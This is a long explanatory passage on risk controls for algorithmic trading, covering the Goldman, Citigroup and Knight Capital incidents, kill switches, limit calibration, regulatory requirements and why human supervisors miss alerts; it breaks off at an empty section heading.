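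About 1.5 million options contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. SEC Actions puts the potential loss at $500 million and the final loss at about $38 million, after the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The employee worked in monitoring rather than on a trading desk, but independence from the desk is little help if the person restarts the orders before finding out why they stopped. ESMA's demand for a review before anyone overrides a hard block addresses this better than its rule about who may do so. A tripped throttle is evidence of a fault, especially on the day a firm introduces new software.

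Other controls might have made up for the mistake. The SEC found that Goldman's pre-market price checks were unreasonably wide, and that bands like those it used in regular hours would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders. Separately, Goldman calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it passed its capital threshold.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

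In Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022, some limits were too high, others were missing, and a trader could dismiss warnings with one click. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe the error in unusual detail.

That morning, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked to sell futures on a global share index. A trader in London set out to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered this one directly into the desk's order management system, PTE.

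PTE accepted either the dollar value of a basket or the number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE substituted a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

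At 08:56, PTE opened a warning box with 711 messages. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could proceed without reading the rest. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages were hard blocks and the others were soft warnings. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

The hard blocks applied to each stock in the basket, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

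| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its orders over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading volume, so it offered only small slices of the $189 billion at a time. This probably limited the damage more than any alert did. Four controls in the execution system also suspended 242 of the orders after they began trading, but the other 42, worth $24.6 billion, stayed active. The main index of European shares outside the UK still fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

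Citigroup's systems produced plenty of evidence that the bank was responsible for the market's fall. In the first six seconds, the execution system issued 284 alerts, one for every order, because each was above $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was on scheduled leave, and the electronic execution desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients, was covering for it. Its staff noticed the market falling, phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. They did not connect the fall with the alerts, although the PRA notes that the alerts could be traced to a single desk and trader.

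Another team independently monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The orders were no longer live after 09:10, and the team did not email the execution desk until 09:31. It followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake more or less by accident, after opening the bank's risk system at 09:07 to check how a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected a long position of just over $1 billion, but the system showed a short position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing fast. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, and the last orders stopped at 09:10:30.

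The selling lasted just under 14 minutes, at an average of about $1.7 million a second. If someone had read the first alerts, called the trader and got the basket cancelled within two minutes, sales at that rate would have come to about $200 million instead of $1.4 billion.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The PRA took the case especially seriously because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. The bank's own auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate.

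### Which single control would have been enough?

The FCA identifies two hard blocks, either of which would have stopped the whole basket before it reached the algorithm. One is a cap on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since May 2013, and in 2022 it stood at $4 billion, but the bank had not extended it to London. The other is a cap on each order at 95% of the stock's average daily volume. In London, the bank already applied this cap to orders sent straight to an exchange or outside broker, but not to those sent through its algorithms.

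The single-stock cap would not have been enough, even at a sensible level. The trader meant to sell about $166,000 of each stock on average, and the mistake made every order about 7,700 times too large. A $2 billion cap could let through any order meant to be under roughly $260,000, unless it broke the separate limit on the number of shares. Citigroup cut the cap to $250 million three days after the incident. That would catch many more of the orders, but an intended $30,000 order would still pass, and 100 orders just below the new cap could total nearly $25 billion.

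A cap on the total is therefore the more natural defence against a mistake in the size of a basket. Citigroup added a $4 billion cap in London on 13 May 2022, along with the cap based on daily volume. But $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A basket 50 times too large, at $2.9 billion, would have been within the cap, and the bank could have sold twice as much as it did. The cap based on daily volume might have caught some of those orders, depending on the stock, but the bank would have had to rely on its soft blocks for the rest.

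PTE already had a soft block on baskets above $100 million, and it triggered that morning. But because the data feed was down, the warning showed only that the basket's total value could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings. A hard block that relied on the same feed would have worked only if it treated an unknown value as a breach, as the soft block apparently did.

Better soft blocks might also have been enough, though less reliably. If PTE had required the trader to type the basket's total value before continuing, the trader would have had to enter hundreds of billions of dollars. Retyping the number of units would have been less useful, since the trader already had 58 million in mind. But the trader clicked through the final box even though it showed the correct total, so relying on any warning that a person can dismiss would be unwise. A later section discusses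 why people miss warnings when there are so many.

### Keeping limits up to date

One of the four controls that operated during Citigroup's sale suspended trading in a stock once it had moved too far from its price when the order arrived. The limit was 5% until March 2020, when the execution desk raised it to 15% because the COVID outbreak had made markets more volatile. That was reasonable, since a 5% limit would have interrupted many legitimate orders that month, but nobody reviewed the new limit for the next two years.

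At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold. The lower threshold could not have prevented the incident, because the control acts only after the price has moved. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days.

Limits can easily drift upwards, because a limit that is too tight annoys traders every day until someone raises it, and nobody minds a loose one until it fails. An expiry date on every temporary increase would help, because the old limit would return unless someone made a case for the new one. ESMA lets firms decide how often to recalibrate, but expects them to do it often enough to keep the limits effective, given how quickly the underlying conditions change.

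ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they revise it. A soft block that triggers constantly may lead traders to ignore it. In November 2020, a trader on the same Citigroup desk dismissed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often got that pop-up because of market data problems. Override counts are as informative as trigger counts, because a warning that traders override every time is either too sensitive or unread.

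A count of zero is harder to interpret, because the limit may be too high or there may have been no bad orders to catch. Merrill Lynch periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected, but SEC Actions reports that the reviewers never considered whether such high thresholds were effective. One way to test whether a limit is too high is to add a zero to each of last month's real orders and count how many would pass.

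Firms must also test that the controls still work. ESMA expects tests before a control goes live, after major changes to an algorithm that contains it, and after incidents or market changes that cast doubt on it. In January 2021, the year before the basket error, Citigroup's business side asked its technology staff to switch off some checks in the bank's order router because another system already made them. A software bug also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volumes and prices. Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, and the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time the bank stopped it. The bank's monitoring staff had received no alerts because the alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled.

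The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing controls one system at a time and never following a trade through all the systems. A test of the whole route could be as simple as entering an absurd order in a test environment and seeing where it stops. Such a test might also have revealed that there was no cap on the total value of a basket on its way to an algorithm.

Regulators have found problems at other firms too. ESMA's 2024 review, prompted by the Nordic flash crash that coincided with Citigroup's sales, found uneven practice across the EU. ESMA has since clarified that a block the desk can override does not count as a hard block, which suggests that some firms had assumed it did. The FCA's August 2025 review was more favourable, but it still found unclear ownership of controls at some firms.

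### Limits that adjust to the market

A firm can avoid some manual recalibration by letting a limit follow market conditions. For a limit on price moves, a simple rule is

limit = 5 × the stock's typical daily price move over recent weeks

If a limit is set at five times a stock's typical daily move, a stock that typically moves 1% a day has a 5% limit. If volatility triples, the limit widens to 15%, as Citigroup's did in March 2020. Unlike Citigroup's, it narrows again when the market calms down, without anyone having to remember to change it.

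If a limit widens with volatility, a faulty algorithm can loosen its own limit. When its orders push the price around, measured volatility rises and the limit widens, which lets the algorithm push the price further. Measuring volatility over several weeks slows this down, and a fixed maximum eventually stops it. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the market impact of their own orders during the day, where feasible, and update their controls accordingly. This could help a firm tell whether its own orders are causing the volatility.

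Limits on order size should usually shrink when fewer shares are trading, because the same order then has a larger effect. A limit based on average volume over many days adjusts too slowly. On a public holiday such as 2 May 2022, 95% of average daily volume may be more than the whole market trades that day. A limit that followed trading minute by minute would adjust in time, but if many firms used one, their shrinking orders could reduce market depth further and tighten the limits again.

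## What a kill switch does and what it leaves open

Unlike a risk limit, a kill switch stops every order from the program, trader or firm it covers, including the correct ones. It blocks new orders and cancels unfilled ones, but it doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm keeps whatever position those trades left it with.

The legal definition in the EU and the UK is narrower. Article 12 of RTS 6 defines kill functionality as the ability to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The article does not mention blocking new orders. But cancelling alone may achieve little, because a faulty program could replace 500 cancelled orders a second later.

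### Other kinds of stop

Several other controls also interrupt trading, and it is easy to confuse them with a kill switch.

| Control | Who imposes it | New orders | Unfilled orders | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A firm, its broker or an exchange | Blocked | Cancelled | Unchanged |
| Pause | A firm's own system, for a time | Held back | Cancelled or left in place | Unchanged |
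| Trading halt | An exchange, on everyone | Cannot trade | Depends on the exchange's rules | Unchanged |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | An exchange, when a firm's connection drops | Cannot arrive by that connection | Cancelled | Unchanged |
| Liquidation | A firm, or a broker or clearing firm on its behalf | Sent in order to reduce the position | May remain | Reduced |

A pause can end automatically, but a person should have to authorise a restart after a kill. A pause that leaves orders in the market is risky because other firms can trade against those orders while the program that should be updating the orders' prices is idle.

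Cancel-on-disconnect matters to any firm that plans to stop its trading by cutting the connection. After Knight Capital's malfunction in 2012, *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012) described a hardware switch from Mantara, a risk software company, that ended a firm's trading session at the network equipment. This blocks new orders even if the trading program does not respond to instructions. But orders already at the exchange will stay there unless the exchange cancels them on disconnection, and the firm may stop receiving reports of which ones have traded. Mantara's chief executive, Michael Chin, had a commercial interest in recommending that firms be able to kill a strategy at both the order level and the network level, but the advice is sound.

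### From the decision to the restart

A kill switch has to stop new orders first. It should block them at the firm's gateway or beyond, because a faulty program may not respond to an instruction to stop. Chin similarly said that monitoring must sit outside the trading system, in case the same failure disables both. The block should also cover amendments that make an order larger, but it must let cancellations through.

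The firm then cancels its unfilled orders. Cancelling 10,000 orders one at a time, at 500 a second, takes 20 seconds. Some exchanges let a firm cancel all its orders with a single message, which is faster and less likely to hit a message limit.

A cancellation is only a request until the exchange confirms it. Suppose a firm holds 40,000 shares and tries to cancel 500 unfilled orders to buy 200 shares each. The exchange confirms 470 cancellations, reports that 20 orders traded before the requests arrived, and sends no answer about the other 10. The 20 trades added 4,000 shares and the 10 unconfirmed orders could add another 2,000, so the firm will end up with between 44,000 and 46,000. It should treat the unconfirmed orders as live until the exchange accounts for them, by telephone if necessary.

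Staff next reconcile the firm's record of its position with the exchange's drop copy and the records of its broker or clearing firm. An error in the firm's record may have caused the program to misbehave, and a hedge based on that record would be the wrong size.

Until then, the firm can't sensibly decide whether to keep the position, hedge it or sell it. Hedging and selling both require new orders, which a firm-wide kill switch will block unless the firm has kept a separate route open, such as a trader entering orders by hand under tight limits. Without such a route, the firm may be stuck with the position. The Senior Supervisors Group warns that an algorithm's unexpected failure during the day could force a firm to carry far more risk overnight than it intended.

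Restarting calls for more caution than stopping, because it can repeat the original fault. Someone independent of the trading desk should authorise it, after staff have found the cause. Goldman Sachs's staff skipped this in 2013 when they lifted message throttles that had tripped for a good reason. The program may also need new instructions. If an execution algorithm with 90 minutes left to sell 80,000 shares was stopped for an hour, it would have to sell three times as fast to finish on time.

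### How much to stop, and who decides

A firm can use a kill switch to stop one algorithm, one trader, one client, its trading on one exchange, or all its trading. A narrow stop leaves programs that are working properly running. The Australian markets regulator, ASIC (2025), argues in *Proposed amendments to the ASIC market integrity rules* that a kill switch for individual algorithms would help prevent flash crashes without suspending a firm's whole trading system.

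A narrow stop works only if the firm knows which algorithm is at fault and which orders belong to it. Article 12 therefore requires firms to be able to trace every order to the algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible. If staff can't find the source within seconds and orders are still going out, they should stop everything that might be sending them.

They also need to know which programs depend on each other. Suppose one program quotes prices to other traders and a second hedges the resulting trades. Killing only the hedging program is much riskier than killing only the quoting program, because the firm keeps building up a position that nothing offsets.

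A broker or clearing firm can also cut off a client, usually because it would have to pay if the client couldn't. But if a fund buys shares through one broker and sells matching futures through another, the first broker sees only a large purchase and could cut off the fund even though it is fully hedged. A phone call would clear this up if there were time. The exchange is a useful backstop when a firm's own systems have failed, since it can cancel orders that the firm cannot reach.

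Automatic triggers are faster than people, who often take much longer to diagnose a fault than to press a button. But they act just as quickly on a mistake, so one bad price can create a false loss and shut down a healthy program.

One compromise is to automate only the block on orders that would increase the firm's position, so the firm can still reduce its risk while a person decides whether to cancel everything. It would still need a repeated-execution throttle to catch a program that buys and sells in equal amounts.

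### A hedge interrupted halfway

Suppose an algorithm is due to buy $100 million of shares and sell $100 million of futures that track them. A loss on one side should match a gain on the other, so the firm is not betting on the market. The algorithm buys the shares first. A supervisor sees the heavy buying and kills the algorithm when it has bought $60 million of shares and sold no futures.

Prices then fall by 3%, and the firm loses

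$60 million × 3% = $1.8 million

If the algorithm had finished before the fall, the shares would have lost $3 million and the futures would have gained $3 million. The table compares this with other outcomes, ignoring trading costs and assuming that all trading finishes before prices move.

| What happens | Shares held | Futures sold | Prices fall 3% | Prices rise 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trade finishes | $100m | $100m | $0 | $0 |
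| Kill, then do nothing | $60m | $0 | −$1.8m | +$1.8m |
| Kill, then sell $60m of futures | $60m | $60m | $0 | $0 |
| Kill, then sell the planned $100m of futures | $60m | $100m | +$1.2m | −$1.2m |
| No kill, but the futures side is broken | $100m | $0 | −$3.0m | +$3.0m |

The last row shows why the supervisor may have been right. If a fault had prevented the algorithm from selling futures, letting it run would have increased the loss to $3 million. From the outside, a working algorithm that buys the shares first looks the same as a broken one that will never sell the futures.

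In either case, the supervisor should hedge after using the kill switch. If selling $60 million of futures by hand costs 0.05%, the firm pays $30,000 to remove a risk of losing $1.8 million. The size of the hedge must be based on the reconciled position, because completing the original instruction would leave the firm with a $40 million short position.

The algorithm's design made the kill expensive. If it had sold $5 million of futures after each $5 million of shares it bought, a kill would have left at most $5 million unhedged, and the 3% fall would have cost no more than $150,000. Before launching an algorithm, a firm could ask what position it would hold if someone stopped the algorithm at the worst possible moment.

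An EU market maker's quoting agreement is a weak reason to leave a faulty program running. ESMA points out that market makers must have systems and controls that enable them to fulfil these agreements at all times, but the agreements require quoting for only half of the trading day, and a 20-minute stop still leaves plenty of time for that.

The effect on other traders is a better reason to be careful with a kill switch. Suppose there are orders to buy 10,000 shares within a cent of the current price, and 4,000 of them come from one market maker. If the market maker's kill switch cancels its orders, someone selling 8,000 shares will fill the remaining 6,000 and have to sell the other 2,000 at lower prices.

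When a broker stops an algorithm that is trading for a client, the client bears much of the cost. If the broker kills the algorithm after it has sold 120,000 of a fund's 200,000 shares, and the price then falls from $50 to $49, the fund receives $80,000 less for the remaining shares, while the broker loses nothing on them. The broker therefore needs to tell the fund immediately, so the fund can decide whether to wait or have someone else finish the sale. If the fund sends the other 80,000 shares to a second broker before the first has confirmed its cancellations, the fund may sell some of them twice.

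### Is stopping always the safe choice?

A firm might adopt the simple rule that staff should stop an algorithm whenever they are in doubt. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. Losses come from new orders.
2. Stopping ends new orders.
3. Stopping costs little.
4. One firm's stop affects only that firm.

If all four were true, stopping would always be the safe choice.

Losses in a runaway loop come mostly from new orders, which a kill switch stops. This keeps the position from growing, but it doesn't cap the loss on what the firm already holds. A 10% fall in the $60 million of shares, for example, would have cost the firm $6 million without a single new order.

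A kill switch stops new orders, but orders already on their way can still trade, cancellations can be delayed, and a switch that covers one system may miss another. A firm that has tested its switch under realistic conditions can reasonably treat these as engineering problems and expect a well-built switch to leave only a few seconds of unwanted trading. But the firm may also need new orders to hedge, so stopping all of them isn't always desirable.

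**Stopping costs little.** An interrupted hedge or client order can be expensive. The natural reply is that a malfunction can cost far more. A firm can weigh the two by stopping when

chance of a fault × cost of letting a faulty program run > chance of no fault × cost of stopping a sound program

Suppose a faulty program would lose $2 million while staff investigated, and stopping a sound one would cost $100,000. The firm should then stop the program if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 5%. A threshold that low comes close to supporting the rule. But if stopping a sound program would cost $1 million, the threshold rises to about 33%, and a vague suspicion is no longer enough to justify stopping.

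The weakest premise is that one firm's stop affects only that firm. Suppose 20 market makers each supply 5% of the market depth. If one stops, 95% remains, and the others can probably fill the gap. If 12 stop, only 40% remains. Each of the 12 could have done the calculation above correctly and still contributed to this loss, because the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else.

A faulty program harms the market too, which is a strong argument for stopping it, but that doesn't justify stopping a sound program just because prices are moving fast. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about Article 12, suggests that a firm with a single button for all its trading should have "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

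The answer does not describe those procedures. A market maker could first block trades that add to its position, then quote smaller amounts, and withdraw completely only if the problem continued. This gradual approach would suit a sound program in an abnormal market, but a runaway loop needs an immediate stop.

### What the law requires

Article 12 covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. ESMA's answer allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button, provided that a single decision can result in the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset. A firm with five separate systems could therefore have five switches. But if one person has to operate them in turn and each takes ten seconds, the last orders will stay live for 50 seconds, so the withdrawal would arguably not be immediate.

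Firms that outsource their algorithms keep the same duty. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA expects these firms to be able to suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent or help.

Article 18 of RTS 7, the companion regulation for trading venues, requires exchanges to have their own kill switch. The UK version appears in the FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* (2017). A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations: when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and when the venue or the regulator has suspended the member. The same applies to clients with sponsored access.

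The venue must also be able to suspend a member's access at the request of a clearing firm, or of the clearing house if its rules allow it. It is unclear whether the venue may also cancel the member's waiting orders after such a request, because the only suspensions on the list of situations for cancelling orders are those initiated by the venue or the regulator.

The US market access rule has no section on kill switches. Its financial thresholds automatically block new orders, but it does not expressly require brokers to cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. A broker that couldn't cancel them would still struggle to show that its controls were reasonably designed. The SEC penalised Knight under the rule for the firm's own orders, although Flanagan had reported a view in 2012 that the rule's controls were aimed mainly at brokers' customers.

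*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires exchanges to keep the ability to use a kill switch on orders from a particular algorithm's identification number, according to the text published by Tax Management India. The circular describes the switch as the last level of defence against a malfunction and says it should trigger automatically under pre-defined conditions. After two postponements, SEBI (2025) set 1 April 2026 as the date from which the framework would bind all stockbrokers.

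In Australia, share brokers must already have controls that can immediately suspend, limit or prohibit automated order processing, and controls that can cancel individual messages. ASIC can also order a broker to stop. ASIC's powers over futures firms are much weaker because those powers concern connections to exchange-supplied terminals, which have not existed since 2017.

In August 2025, ASIC proposed extending the kill-switch requirement to individual algorithms and bringing the futures rules into line. It published the amending rules and its response to feedback on 24 September 2026. According to *Financial Services in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Hall & Wilcox, the reforms take effect in 2028 and require firms to test, monitor and govern their algorithms.

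### Testing and actual use

Regulators have published more about how firms should test kill switches than about how well the switches work. The Senior Supervisors Group says firms must document and test "break glass" procedures, which automatically notify other staff when someone takes an emergency action. It also wants firms to regularly test how they would coordinate with exchanges and clearing agencies. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting an algorithm whenever a firm changes its kill-switch logic.

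There seem to be no public statistics on how often firms use their kill switches or how often the switches fail. Most of the detailed evidence comes from enforcement cases, which probably make kill switches look less reliable than they are, because regulators have little to investigate when a switch stops trading quickly.

Still, those cases show that cancelling can be harder than it sounds. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken basket in 2022. A useful test would therefore measure the time from the decision to cancel until the last confirmed cancellation, with thousands of orders open and the systems under heavy load. It should also include the telephone call the firm would make to its broker or exchange if its own connection failed.

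## Human supervisors: noticing, diagnosing and deciding to stop

A kill switch does nothing until a person or an automatic trigger activates it. When a person has to decide, much of the delay comes before they press the button, because they have to notice that something is odd, work out whether it is a fault, and perhaps get permission to stop the program.

### Approving orders and watching them

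A person can approve each order before it goes out, or watch the algorithm trade and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the watcher a human "on the loop".

The main difference between approving orders and watching the algorithm is what happens when the person does nothing. If an approver gets distracted, no orders go out, but the algorithm keeps trading if a watcher does.

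Approval suits large, infrequent decisions, such as whether to enter a parent order, but it is impractical for child orders. An average parent order produces about 130 child orders, so a trader who took three seconds to check each one would spend six and a half minutes clicking continuously. A trader who did this all day would probably soon stop reading the orders.

Human supervisors mostly watch totals, such as the algorithm's position, profit and rate of trading, rather than approve individual orders. This is less work, but it is harder in one respect, because they have to notice that a decision is needed instead of being asked for one.

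A firm can combine the two by making an algorithm stop unless a supervisor confirms every few minutes that they are still watching. Each confirmation proves that someone is at the desk, though not that they are paying attention.

### What a delay costs

A simple model of the loss before a stop is

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to get authority + time to act)

Suppose a faulty program loses $5,000 a second. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 180 seconds to diagnose the fault, 90 seconds to reach someone who can authorise a stop, and 10 seconds to carry it out. The table shows how much various improvements would save.

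| Change | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 seconds | $1.5 million |
| The alert arrives five seconds sooner | 295 seconds | $1.475 million |
| The supervisor needs no permission | 210 seconds | $1.05 million |
| The supervisor stops first and diagnoses later | 120 seconds | $600,000 |
| Both of the last two changes | 30 seconds | $150,000 |
| An automatic stop triggers at a $50,000 loss | 10 seconds | $50,000 |

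Faster alerts hardly help, because supervisors spend most of their response time diagnosing the problem rather than noticing it. They can stop the program first and diagnose the problem afterwards.

But stopping first is expensive if the program turns out to be sound. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, and that stopping a sound program would cost $100,000. Stopping immediately has an expected cost of 70% × $100,000, or $70,000. Waiting has an expected cost of 30% × $5,000, or $1,500 a second. So even a diagnosis that was certain to be right would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about 47 seconds.

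The model also assumes that the loss grows at a steady rate. If a program is building up an unwanted position, the loss may grow faster than that, because the firm will push the price further when it gets rid of a larger position. If the cost per dollar rises in proportion to the size of the position, then

loss = constant × (rate of buying × time to stop)²

and taking twice as long to stop costs four times as much.

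### What EU law asks of supervisors

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 covers human monitoring. Whenever a firm is sending orders, it must monitor in real time all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading. It must look for signs of disorderly trading, including across markets and products if the firm or its clients trade in several. A program's trading may seem harmless on each of two exchanges but strange when both are viewed together.

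The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this monitoring, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. Whichever function does it must be independent of the trader. It can be an outside company, as long as it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader when necessary.

The trader knows what the algorithm is for but may be reluctant to stop something that makes money. Risk staff have less reason to hope that a strange trade is a clever one, but they know less about the strategy. Having both watch makes sense if they don't tend to miss the same faults. If each misses one fault in five and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one fault in 25. But if they miss the same faults because they rely on the same slow screen, both will miss one in five, and the firm gains nothing from the second person. Article 16 requires risk staff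 to be independent of the trader's authority but does not mention independent data.

The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of an event. Alerts should flag breaches of pre-trade limits and signs of disorderly trading, according to the European Commission's preamble to the regulation. The system must also alert staff when the firm's algorithms, or orders from clients with direct electronic access, have triggered an exchange's circuit breaker, which automatically interrupts trading after a sharp price move.

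The five-second deadline applies only to the alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for acting "as soon as possible" after an alert, but Article 16 sets no numerical deadline for either. A firm could therefore meet the five-second deadline and still take half an hour to stop. A deadline for responding would be hard to choose because a runaway loop needs a response within seconds, but a supervisor who had to act that fast on every alert would stop many sound programs.

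Article 16 includes measures to shorten the search for someone with authority. Regulators, exchanges and, where relevant, clearing firms must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must regularly test its communication channels, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A firm can eliminate the search by giving its supervisors standing permission to stop any algorithm, but the article does not require this.

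Exchanges must also monitor members' orders, both individually and in total, under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, part of the UK version of RTS 7. They have the same five-second deadline for alerts. An exchange may therefore phone a firm before the firm's own staff have noticed a problem, but the call helps only if the person who answers can stop the algorithm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

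On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes trying to find and fix a fault in a program that was still trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The fault came from a software update that was meant to let Knight's customers use a new programme for retail investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The update added code to Knight's order router, which split parent orders into child orders. The new code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

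Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded these parent orders as filled, but the router never received this information. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order.

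Knight had an early chance to notice the fault. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that identified the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

Even without the e-mails, senior staff noticed a problem at the open, when they saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Diagnosing and stopping the fault therefore seem to have taken much longer than noticing it.

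The tools made diagnosis harder. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, and in heavy trading it was delayed and inaccurate. It didn't send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure or display the limits, so anyone watching had to know already that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. The 97 e-mails named the function responsible, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open.

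Knight also had no procedures for supervisors to follow in a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to fix the router while it was still sending orders. The SEC concluded that these staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural step because the trouble had started on the new code's first day of use. But those servers still had Power Peg, and with the new code gone, the flag activated it there too, so more parent orders set off the same fault. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the wrong diagnosis would have delayed the fix without causing more unwanted trades.

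By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These total about $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. The true rate was probably uneven, but even at a tenth of the average, they would have passed it in about eight seconds.

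Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would block orders. Even a loose automatic limit would have prevented most of the damage. If the positions had grown at their average rate, a block at $100 million, 50 times the actual limit, would have triggered after about 40 seconds, when they were 1.5% of their final size. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight had nothing similar for the router.

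Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the value of the positions. If it had stopped the router after five minutes, it would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate, and a 7% loss on them would have been about $51 million. If the cost per dollar rises with the size of the position, as in the squared formula above, the loss would have been less than $6 million. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that Knight should have stopped the router long before anyone understood the fault.

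Knight had reason to hesitate, because the router generally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders. But a few minutes' interruption could hardly have cost as much as the faulty trading. Stopping would also have helped other traders, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

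### Why people miss warnings

Ignoring warnings can become a sensible habit when nearly all of them are false. Knight's staff, who did not read the e-mails, and Citigroup's trader, who dismissed hundreds of warnings in 2022, may therefore deserve less blame than they seem to.

Suppose a supervisor watches 200 programs, each of which sets off one false alert a day, and a real fault occurs among them about once every 60 trading days. The supervisor then sees about 12,000 false alerts for each real fault. Someone who assumed every alert was false would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each alert takes two minutes to investigate, a day's 200 alerts take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of the working day.

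Even if raising the threshold removed 90% of the false alerts, about 1,200 would remain for each real fault, and the supervisor might then miss some faults altogether.

Combining alerts helps more. A runaway loop tends to set off several kinds of alert at once, such as those for a high order rate, a growing position and a parent order that has traded more than its full size. One message listing all three is much stronger evidence than three separate messages among 200. Systems should also merge repeated messages into one with a count. Knight's 97 e-mails arrived about once a minute, which might look routine, but a single notice that the router had produced the same unfamiliar error 97 times since 8:01 would have been hard to dismiss.

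Alerts should also show how much money is at stake, so that the supervisor can start with the largest sum. Each alert needs one person responsible for it, because when a message goes to a whole group, everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Overload is worst in an abnormal market. If prices jump and all 200 programs set off an alert in the same minute, the supervisor has more than six hours of work and no way of knowing which alert matters. The quickest way to clear the alerts is to stop every program. Supervisors at other firms will see the same price jump and may well stop their programs too.

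A firm could instead pause a program automatically if nobody answers an alert within, say, 30 seconds. This would have worked well for Knight. But if the alert depends on market prices, an overloaded supervisor's failure to answer would cause a mass withdrawal that nobody had decided on. This rule is therefore safer for alerts about the firm's own behaviour, such as a parent order trading too much.

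### Errors that pass between teams

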